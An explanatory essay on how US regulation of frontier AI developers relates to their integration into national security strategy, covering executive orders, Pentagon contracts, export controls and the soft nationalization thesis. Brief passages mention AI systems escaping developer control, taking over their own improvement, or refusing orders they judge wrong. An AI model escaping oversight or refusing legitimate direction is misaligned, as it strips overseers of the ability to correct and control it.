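# Government regulation of frontier AI developers and national security strategy

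## What regulation, integration and independence mean here

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk runs. Governments want to impose rules on these companies that the state can enforce by penalty, prohibition or court order, because a capable model can help someone attack a network or build a weapon, and because its developer may lose control of it. Governments also want the models for their national security strategies, which are their plans for using military, intelligence, economic and diplomatic means against rivals and threats.

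A government that starts by inspecting models for safety may end up directing the company that makes them. Clear rules may prevent this by keeping the two roles separate.

The matter became pressing in the United States in late 2026. In September the heads of all five companies, along with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, signed an accord on AI with President Donald Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies on measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's chief executive asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and the pace of frontier development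 generally. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that incoming committee chairs promise to investigate AI companies, but find it unclear what form the effort will take.

### The parts of the state

"The government" here means several bodies with different powers and habits. Congress writes the statutes, but has debated frontier AI far more than it has legislated on it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) identifies a single binding federal rule aimed at frontier development, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order, which required companies to share safety-test results with the government, is no longer in force.

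The Commerce Department has two important civilian offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with the developers' agreement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, the licensing rules for technology that goes abroad. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and uses models. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's own, so a model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, cites reports that the NSA was already using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The courts can stop any of these bodies when it exceeds its powers.

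Which agency a company deals with does not settle what kind of relationship it has with the state. Export controls come from a civilian department but openly serve strategic ends. Conversely, Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA examine every covered model before release to see whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, under regulations from Commerce. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but it would run the test under a general rule and for a purpose that any safety regulator might share.

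### Four ways a state acts on a company

A state can regulate a company, buy from it, command it in an emergency, or own it.

Regulation sets a duty and attaches a consequence to breaking it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is a clear example. It would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Lawmakers can also tie duties to particular models or uses; the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for tying them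 to the company as a whole. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 falls outside this definition because it sets up a way for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, and its text expressly denies any authority to require a licence.

When a government buys from a company, it needs the company's consent. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses them to illustrate how a government can obtain strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent of it. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that a liberal democracy has to win private industry's trust, whereas China and Russia can compel companies to do security work. This contrast is too simple, because a liberal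 democracy can also put pressure on companies. A large customer can hurt a supplier just by leaving, and an American agency can also issue a supply chain risk designation, a finding that shuts a supplier out of government contracts on security grounds. The legal publication Lawfare explains that this designation can also restrict the supplier's place in other contractors' supply chains.

Democracies can also compel companies to act. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct companies to put federal orders first, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was resisting the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It is uncertain how much he could have forced Anthropic to do under the Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks that depends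 on what exactly the government demands, and finds ambiguities in the statute that help each side.

In the classic American case of government ownership, President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 against their owners' wishes, and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful. The Trump administration has instead taken stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel with the companies' consent, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The Pentagon's authority to take equity is in dispute. Lawfare reports that Senator Jack Reed noted at a Senate hearing that the Defense Production Act does not mention taking equity. Some people favour public ownership for reasons other than security. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for it so that the models can follow democratic values instead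 of profit.

Real measures combine the four. For example, Executive Order 14110 functioned as regulation, but its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production.

### Five questions and a test of grounds

A company can be on the receiving end of any of these and still stand near to its government's strategy or far from it. Integration is the degree to which a government's strategic aims, and not general law, settle a developer's decisions. Independence is the developer's ability to make and defend those decisions itself, within general law, without punishment for disagreeing with the government. Five questions make the two notions usable:

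1. Who decides on the permitted uses of a model?
2. Who decides when the developer trains and releases it?
3. Who decides which people and countries get it?
4. What must the company tell the state, and what may it tell the public?
5. Can the company disagree openly without punishment?

A strategist would most like to decide how frontier AI is used, when it is released and who the customers are. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted uses, while the government's temporary restriction on Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos line, concerned release and access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a strategic asset that a state may withhold from countries with no developers of their own, and export controls as one way to do so.

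When a company shares information with the state, it matters whether the public can see it too. A company that gives its test results to a regulator and also publishes them has lost little independence. If it hands them over under classification, only the state learns the results, and outsiders can no longer check whether safety or strategy decided what happened next. The June order leans toward classification. According to The Cairo Review, early access under the order is subject to classified benchmarking and confidentiality protections.

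Open disagreement matters partly because only a refusal lets outsiders tell a company that shares its government's aims from one that is under orders. This is why the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk matters so much, though whether it punished a refusal or dealt with an unreliable supplier is disputed. The Cairo Review has its own breakdown: custody of the model, release authority, access and final decision rights. These categories overlap heavily with the ones used here, but they leave out dissent and what a company may say in public.

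The answers can still mislead, because ordinary regulators also make decisions that companies would rather make themselves. A medicines agency decides when a drug may go on sale, but that doesn't make drug companies an arm of foreign policy. So for each answer, it also matters whether the state is applying a published standard that holds for every company in the same position or pursuing a strategic aim. States often pursue strategic aims through discretionary power, which officials can use case by case without a published standard for all companies.

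The test leaves some cases unclear. A published rule can itself serve a strategic aim, as export controls on AI chips do. The company then knows the rule in advance and can argue about its application, but the purpose is still the government's. Such a rule seems to integrate a company more than a safety standard would and less than a private instruction to the same effect. A rule for "every company" may also cover very few. A general law with cost and revenue thresholds like those in the AI Kill Switch Act would reach only the largest developers, and a legislator could in principle draw the thresholds around one of them. That bill is also mixed because its coverage criteria would be public, but the Department of Homeland Security would decide on a slowdown or shutdown case by case, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials.

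### Two imaginary firms

Suppose Firm A sells nothing to the military and works in a country whose law requires a biological-misuse test before any frontier model goes on sale. A civilian agency publishes the test in advance, and it is the same for every developer. It might consist of a set of laboratory-planning tasks and a limit on how much the model may help an untrained person with them.

Firm B works in a country with no statutory duties for AI developers. It builds targeting software, which helps an army choose what to strike. It also delays or speeds up a release when the foreign ministry thinks the new date would suit a negotiation.

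Firm A is regulated but independent. It cannot sell a model that fails the test, and it must show the agency its results. But the agency has no say over its customers or over uses unrelated to biology, and the same rules apply to its competitors. Firm A can also publish its scores, criticize the test publicly, and sue. Firm B is integrated, even though it is unregulated, because its government's strategy determines what it builds and when it releases it.

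Whether Firm B has also lost its independence depends on what would happen if it dropped the targeting work, which the story doesn't say. If it would lose only the contract, it has chosen integration and is free to reverse that choice. It is no longer free to do so if officials would respond by cutting it off from chips or from every other federal customer. Integration and independence are therefore not quite opposites, and a company can cooperate willingly for years before it finds out whether it is free to stop.

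Firm B is the more realistic of the two. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation and presenting themselves as essential to national security. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a closer security partnership with the government, including access to classified threat intelligence. Amodei's later request for binding law suggests that a company can want both partnership and regulation. None of the five leading American developers is a good match for Firm A. Four of them took the 2025 Pentagon awards, and federal testing before release remains voluntary.

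China offers a rough example of the same contrast. The Cairo Review describes dense controls over Chinese AI companies, from model registration to the allocation of computing power, but finds no evidence that these companies are deeply involved in military work. Meanwhile, the Pentagon and the NSA use models from American companies that face far lighter rules. The comparison calls for some caution, because absence of evidence counts for less in a closed political system and a company that takes administrative guidance from party officials hardly fits the description of Firm A.

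The thought experiment shows only that regulation does not logically entail integration and that integration can arise without regulation. Whether regulation tends to cause integration is an empirical question, and companies that start in Firm A's position may seldom stay there.

### The soft nationalization thesis

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predict that the two will merge. They use the term "soft nationalization" for growing state control over private developers through many separate powers, without full public ownership. They argue that private American companies lead the field, that advanced AI will affect the balance of world power, and that the US government has for decades treated its military and technological lead as a top priority. They conclude that the government will take more control of these companies as their models improve, one power at a time, as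 events seem to demand. They forecast this but do not recommend it.

Their list contains thirteen sets of powers in four groups, and within most sets the options run from mild to drastic.

| Group | Milder powers | Stronger powers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring, government liaisons inside the company, one-off contracts | Board seats, appointment of executives, merger into a federal agency |
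| Operations | Reports on training milestones, customers, uses and computing power | Development licences, bans on large training runs, the state as sole distributor |
| Security | Cybersecurity rules, incident reports, clearances for key staff | Classified research, limits on researchers' travel, a government-held off switch |
| Finance | A minority stake, special taxes | A majority stake, full purchase |

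On this view, the boundary between regulation and nationalization is unclear because each measure is a small step from the one before. The Cairo Review lists similar measures in chronological order, starting with visibility through reports and evaluations, followed by conditional permission, and then classified work and priority access for the state. A single national AI project would be near the nationalization end of this range, though *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says even that would not require literal nationalization.

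Cheng and Katzke think full public ownership is unlikely. Policymakers would fear that removing competition and its incentives would endanger the country's technological lead. Buying the companies would also be very expensive, since in 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and Nvidia about $3 trillion. A government could try to take only the AI laboratories, but these are so closely tied to the rest of each business that doing so would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Ownership would also gain the government little, since a combination of lesser powers can probably meet its security needs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. It argues that governments take control of the strategic applications of such technologies but do not seek to own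 the underlying science.

An early reader of the post objected that these reasons treat AI as a normal industry. If officials became really alarmed about superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, they would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles and nationalize the companies or do something indistinguishable from it. Cheng and Katzke answered that owning frontier AI and controlling it are different things. The US government wants control over a few applications, such as cyber operations and weapons, so it is not obvious what ownership would add. The disagreement depends on how alarmed officials become, and perhaps also on whether an alarmed government would trust indirect control. Events in 2026 have not settled it. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalization is already under way and that formal nationalization is not close, but it also mentions Trump's interest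 in public stakes in the leading companies and a draft Senate bill that refers to "potential nationalization".

The thesis has held up fairly well as a forecast, although Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 took a power away, which one would not expect if government control were growing steadily. The larger problem is that the thesis is too easy to confirm. Its list of powers runs from incident reports to full purchase, so almost anything a government does to a developer will count in its favour. Another reader pointed out that most industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them softly nationalized. Cheng and Katzke accepted this and agreed that the label is a poor one for many of the individual powers, especially monitoring and oversight.

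The five questions distinguish kinds of government involvement that the thesis does not clearly separate. A permanent government liaison, for example, is a fairly mild entry on the list. In one of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, rival states lure away American researchers, and liaisons inside the companies identify the key people so that the government can forbid them to work abroad or travel to certain countries. An inspector could have the same access but use it to check the company's safety tests against a published standard. The two officials involve the government to a similar degree, but the test of grounds separates them. The inspector changes what the company must tell the state, under a rule that also binds its competitors, while the liaison serves a plan against a rival state. An approval requirement for large training runs could fall on either side, depending on whether the criterion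 is a published danger threshold or the state of relations with China. A contract, which is also on the list, leaves a company independent as long as it can refuse the next one and lose only the money.

Some cases are still unclear. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models and continuous consultation before major launches, although the June order makes access optional. Because this expectation is unwritten, no one can compare it with a published standard. Whether it is a requirement in practice would become clear only if a company declined and officials had to decide whether to accept the refusal.

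## The argument that regulation draws companies into state security work

Firm A had to pass a published biology test and otherwise ran its own affairs. Such a company is possible, but it may not last. The worry is that rules for frontier developers start a process that ends with security officials helping to decide what the companies build and release. Pieces of this worry turn up in many places, and together they make an argument with six premises:

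1. The harms that justify special rules for frontier developers are also threats to national security. They include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model.
2. Security agencies hold much of the expertise and secret information that a regulator needs to judge these harms.
3. The regulator will therefore be a security agency or depend on one.
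4. Clearances, shared tests and early access make it easier for the state to use the models.
5. A body that can delay a release can ask for favours in return for approving it.
6. Companies adapt by presenting themselves as national assets.

If all this is right, binding rules tend to increase integration, even when the legislators who wrote them wanted only safety.

The premises describe tendencies, so one well-behaved regulator would not refute them. The argument also doesn't need all six, because once a security agency takes part in regulation, either shared access (premise 4) or bargaining (premise 5) could lead to integration on its own. Premise 6 adds that companies will assist the process.

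### Who becomes the regulator

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes making frontier developers seek official approval, calls unregulated development a threat to US national security. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) coins the term "security-critical" for sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. It includes frontier AI among them, along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research.

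But that list suggests an objection. Civilian agencies regulate the safety of American airliners and power reactors, so a harm can threaten national security without a security agency being in charge of preventing it. A defender of the argument can reply that what is dangerous and what is useful to security agencies overlap more in AI. An unsafe airliner is no use to an intelligence agency, but a model's ability to find flaws in software makes it both dangerous and useful. This reply works well for cyberattacks but less well for loss of control, since a system that escapes its developer is of little use to strategists either. If the argument is sound, rules about cyber capability should draw companies into state security work more than rules about loss of control do.

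Civilian regulators can build their own expertise, which weakens premise 2. Medicines agencies employ chemists and statisticians, and aviation authorities employ engineers. CAISI already tests AI models from inside the Commerce Department. Much of the relevant knowledge is also inside the companies, where spies have no special advantage over other officials.

The best reply is that a regulator may need secret information even if it has the technical skill to test models. A civilian laboratory can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but it may need an intelligence agency to find out which hostile groups want one and how much progress they have made. So a regulator that has to judge threats probably depends on the security agencies, while one that only measures capabilities against a fixed limit, as Firm A's regulator did, depends on them much less.

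The main objection to premise 3 is that even a regulator that needs secret information could ask for it and still make its own decisions. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave airport screening to a new security agency but left aircraft certification with the civilian aviation regulator.

Securitization theory offers a reason to doubt that such divisions will hold. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed it in the 1990s. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that description. Officials can then make decisions quickly, in secret and outside the usual procedures, and people without clearances find it harder to object.

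Events in the United States in autumn 2026 look like an example. On 30 September Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Four days later Trump put him in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It includes the Pentagon's research chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

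The details support premise 3 less than the headline does. The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on the risks and on what the government should do about them, but it isn't a regulator. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes Clayton as a long-time Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. In his CNBC interview, Clayton said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, and he offered aviation as a model because the government had promoted both the industry and its safety. Treating AI as a security matter has so far made an intelligence official the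 force's chair but has not led to binding rules.

The label also has different effects in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the language of AI security in the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize through the market, and China as part of the infrastructure of state and society. In Europe, talk of security went into a law based on risk classes and conformity assessments. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for the United States but doubtful as a general rule. European practice may partly reflect how few frontier developers Europe has.

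### From inspection to influence

The proposed incident regime shows how premise 4 might work. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case" for it, and after release the developer would have to report any event that weakened a claim in that document. The purpose is protective, but officials would learn from the case and the reports what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak, which would also interest anyone who wanted to use the model against a rival state.

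A legislature could try to keep regulation separate from state security work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including domestic regulation and a US-led partnership between allied states and companies. In principle, a company could answer to the regulator without joining the partnership. The state also does not need a regulator to obtain models, because it can buy them.

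Defenders of the argument can reply that seeing a model weeks before release is worth more than buying it on release day. Tests of a model's cyber ability may also find flaws in real software, and an agency that learned of them could exploit them instead of getting them fixed. Separate institutions would not prevent this unless the law also restricted what they could tell each other. Even so, premise 4 shows only that the state could use the models more easily. A developer whose model the NSA uses may still decide for itself what to train and when to release it. The developer becomes integrated into state security work when officials come to rely on early access and won't let the company withdraw it.

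Dwarkesh Patel defends Premise 5 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a power-hungry leader could make them mean anything. In his examples, officials could call a model deceptive for telling users that the government's tariffs are misguided, a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an "autonomy risk" for refusing orders it judges to be wrong.

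A published standard would take away much of this power. If the law describes the test, sets a deadline for the agency and lets a company sue over a refusal, an official would find it hard to trade approval for military work. However, tests for frontier models go out of date quickly, so legislators will probably leave much to the agency's judgement. Lawsuits are also slow. A company that expects to lose customers over a delay of a few weeks may agree to the work even though it would win in court a year later.

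Premise 5 therefore holds, but mainly as a warning about discretionary power. Patel's examples show that an AI regulator would be only one source of such power. The federal government already controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the large companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. It threatened Anthropic under statutes unrelated to AI. Patel still thinks a purpose-built regulator would make things worse, and he admits he doesn't know how to design one that a government wouldn't be tempted to misuse. He prefers laws against specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and laws that limit the government's own use of it.

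On premise 6, companies do present themselves as national assets, but they also do so without regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which described American technology companies as a key asset for the country and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) warns against relying on unregulated "national champions" in AI and recommends public-utility regulation and publicly owned AI infrastructure as better for national security.

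The threat of regulation may be enough, since Zuckerberg was preparing for questions about a break-up, but that changes the premise from regulation itself to the threat of it. If companies appeal to patriotism to keep rules away, passing a law would remove part of their motive, though it might also give them a new one. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that when rules define the frontier by computing power, the firms that own the infrastructure gain influence over the agenda, and national security becomes a justification for concentrating power in their hands. Not every company that talks about both regulation and national security does so as an adaptation. Amodei has put regulation, the balance of power between state and society, and geopolitics on a single policy agenda, and he may think that all of them matter.

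### Capability as a common cause

More capable models might increase both regulation and companies' integration into state security work, so a correlation between the two would not show that regulation causes integration. For example, a model's ability to break into a power grid is a reason for legislators to restrict it and also for generals to want it.

Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalization thesis rests on this mechanism. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise predicts that the US government will "wake up" to the possibility of human-level AI within a few years. It predicts early steps such as better security at the companies, funding for infrastructure and export controls on chips. It says a national project is likely to follow, but argues that such a project would be too dangerous.

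Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, gives a harsher version of this idea, quoted in Gruber (2026). He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy it, and that an AI company should expect the same to the extent that AI is comparable. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* discusses his view that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is a power struggle between the corporation and the nation-state. On this account, an AI statute makes little difference to companies' integration into state security work, because the state would assert its power over them anyway.

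Patel rejects the nuclear comparison because AI resembles industrialization more than it resembles a single weapon, and because several companies can build it, so a government that one company turns down can go to another. He concedes that he would think differently if only one company could build such systems. The argument therefore depends mainly on how many companies can build frontier AI, because rising capability will push a government much harder towards control when it has no other supplier.

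Wiblin (2026) argues in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that a government that really feared AI's power would deal with the whole industry instead of singling out one company. It would make rules against careless development and leaks of designs to China, ask Congress for new legislation, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Wiblin sees none of this in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and concludes that the government was punishing the company for rejecting its terms.

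His checklist is useful but assumes a well-organized state, and frightened governments often act clumsily. He also recorded the episode in March 2026, before the US–China summit in mid-May. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic's Mythos model was the main reason the two countries discussed a dialogue on governing frontier AI at that summit. That fits the common-cause account better, since a new capability quickly changed what heads of state talked about.

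### Strategy before rules

The causation may also run the other way, with governments first deciding that they must win a race and then weakening or reshaping the rules to suit. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes this process in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls the doctrine behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Under this doctrine, every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a state should win first and regulate later.

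Abiri argues that the doctrine depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three. He disputes the first using rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in those rankings fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. Those figures are too old to show how large the gap is now.

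They also bear on a different question. Abiri's case against the three assumptions is meant to show that the Regulation Sacrifice is a mistake, and governments can act on mistakes. The better evidence that they did act on this one is in his account of politics. He quotes what the companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on an AI Action Plan:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state AI laws could undermine national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
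- Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, so that a single national framework could focus on protecting national security.
- Amazon wrote that technological dynamism and open markets serve the country's economic and security interests best.
- Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen American dominance but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system rapidly.

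Three of the four companies used security to argue for lighter rules or open markets, while Anthropic used it to argue for more government testing. The submissions show which arguments the companies expected to work, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies believed. The White House had already announced that the plan's aim was "global AI dominance", a phrase Google quoted in its reply, and any competent lobbyist would have written in those terms.

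The argument apparently still worked a year later. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, says that Trump dropped a planned 90-day review of frontier models after industry leaders complained that it would slow the country down relative to China. The order he then signed in June 2026 allowed 30 days. Abiri finds a narrower version of the pattern in Beijing. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing of an earlier draft, which would have slowed companies down, but kept security assessments and content controls. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the rush to adopt AI for national security loosens the accepted limits on risk, and that the looser limits then endanger civilian systems too.

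### Discretion where statutes are missing

On one account, the lack of regulation is what draws companies into the state's security strategy. A government without a law for frontier AI still has to respond when a model alarms it, and will use whatever powers it has, many of which are security powers. The campaign group PauseAI makes a similar argument in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, saying that companies can't resist both competition and government coercion by themselves and that binding regulation exists to help them do so.

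The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 best supports this account. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government invoked export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which R Street calls the pre-clearance regime that the order had disclaimed. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, no single legal regime squarely supports the directive. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have given the government clearer authority by creating an export category for model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that export law traditionally assumes that something crosses a border, while customers reach these models on servers inside the United States.

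In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the reading that supports the government. On this reading, the law had no gap, because export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous cyber abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

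PauseAI's version is also weak because its example, the Pentagon dispute, was about what the military could do with a model it had bought. A safety statute requiring tests and incident reports would not have addressed that question. New statutes also don't repeal old powers, so a president could have both a regulator and the export controls. A law would reduce improvised orders only if officials preferred to use it or it expressly required them to.

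### Telling the four accounts apart

The accounts can all be partly true. Capability might explain why the state gets involved, while gaps in the law explain how. But they lead to different predictions about how integration changes after three kinds of event.

| Account | A model becomes much more capable, with no new law | A statute with published tests takes effect | A rival state catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
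| Regulation draws companies in | Little change | Integration rises, mainly at the companies the statute covers | Little change unless new rules follow |
| Capability causes both | Officials seek both rules and access | No rise beyond what capability explains | Little change unless models also improve at home |
| Strategy comes first | Integration rises if the new ability is useful against rivals | Integration depends on the strategic aims written into the statute | Safety rules loosen and security work grows |
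| Missing law invites discretion | One-off orders to particular companies | Fewer one-off orders | More one-off limits on foreign access |

The statute is the most informative event, because the first and last accounts predict opposite results. If Congress passed a law with a cost threshold, researchers could compare developers just above it with developers just below it, whose models would be nearly as capable. A larger rise in security work among the regulated companies would support the six-premise argument and be hard to explain by capability alone. But there are so few frontier developers that the comparison might include only two or three companies on each side, and companies may change their behaviour while a bill is still in committee.

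The Pentagon made its 2025 awards when no binding federal rule applied to frontier developers, so regulation cannot have been the immediate cause of that work. A defender of the argument could reply that the reporting duty in the 2023 order may have started the relationship. Testing this would require knowing whether the officials who received the companies' reports later helped arrange the contracts.

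The bargaining in premise 5 should also show up in how quickly a regulator approves models. The premise would look weak if the regulator approved equally dangerous models equally quickly, whether or not their developers had defence contracts. Slower approvals after a company turned down military work, with no change in its test scores, would be strong evidence for the premise. Outsiders could check this only if the regulator published test scores and approval dates.

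## Federal testing of frontier models in the United States

The only binding federal rule on testing frontier models in the United States lapsed in January 2025. The National Security Agency took its leading role in testing a year and a half later, under an order that companies do not have to comply with. This sequence differs from the one in the six-premise argument, where binding rules come first and security agencies follow.

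### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

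The order's stated purpose for the reports was to ensure a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, so the only binding federal rule for frontier developers rested on a defence statute from the start, although a civilian department administered it.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the higher figure. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

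A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, because a smaller, better-trained model can be more capable than a larger one. But a company, its competitors and its critics could all work out before training whether the rule would apply to the company. In that respect the order resembled the published standard that Firm A faced.

The duty was also limited to reporting. Companies had to report the results of tests they had run themselves, but the government got no right to examine a model, and a company could release a model despite alarming results once it had reported them.

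Section 4.8 of the same order required White House staff to write a national security memorandum on AI, covering its use by the military and the intelligence agencies. This is some of the best evidence that regulation and strategy occur together, since one document both imposed the reporting duty and started the strategic planning. It doesn't show that the duty caused the planning, because the same officials may have wanted both.

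President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The binding rule had lasted less than fifteen months.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Actual testing began separately and was voluntary. In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

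In October 2024, the White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), which Biden's order had called for. It made the institute the main point of contact between AI developers and the government. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a system's ability to act on its own. The Department of Energy would lead testing for nuclear risks, and the NSA would develop the ability to run classified tests of a model's usefulness for cyberattacks.

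This division of work is relevant to premises 2 and 3 of the argument, that a regulator needs secret knowledge and will therefore depend on a security agency. The memorandum acknowledged the need for secret knowledge but still put a civilian office in charge of most of the work. However, the civilian institute's role in testing was now set out in a national security document, alongside instructions for military adoption.

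In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the core of the institute's job, remaining industry's contact point for voluntary testing and continuing the unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, again made CAISI the lead for government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. The plan also assigned it to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. That task has a strategic aim but requires nothing of American developers, so a testing body can serve its government's strategy without involving the companies it tests.

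More companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an executive order on model testing in May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony on the day it was due, telling reporters that he disliked "certain aspects of it". He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* cites two officials for a slightly different account, in which senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put the matter off forever, and the shorter review period was the only big change.

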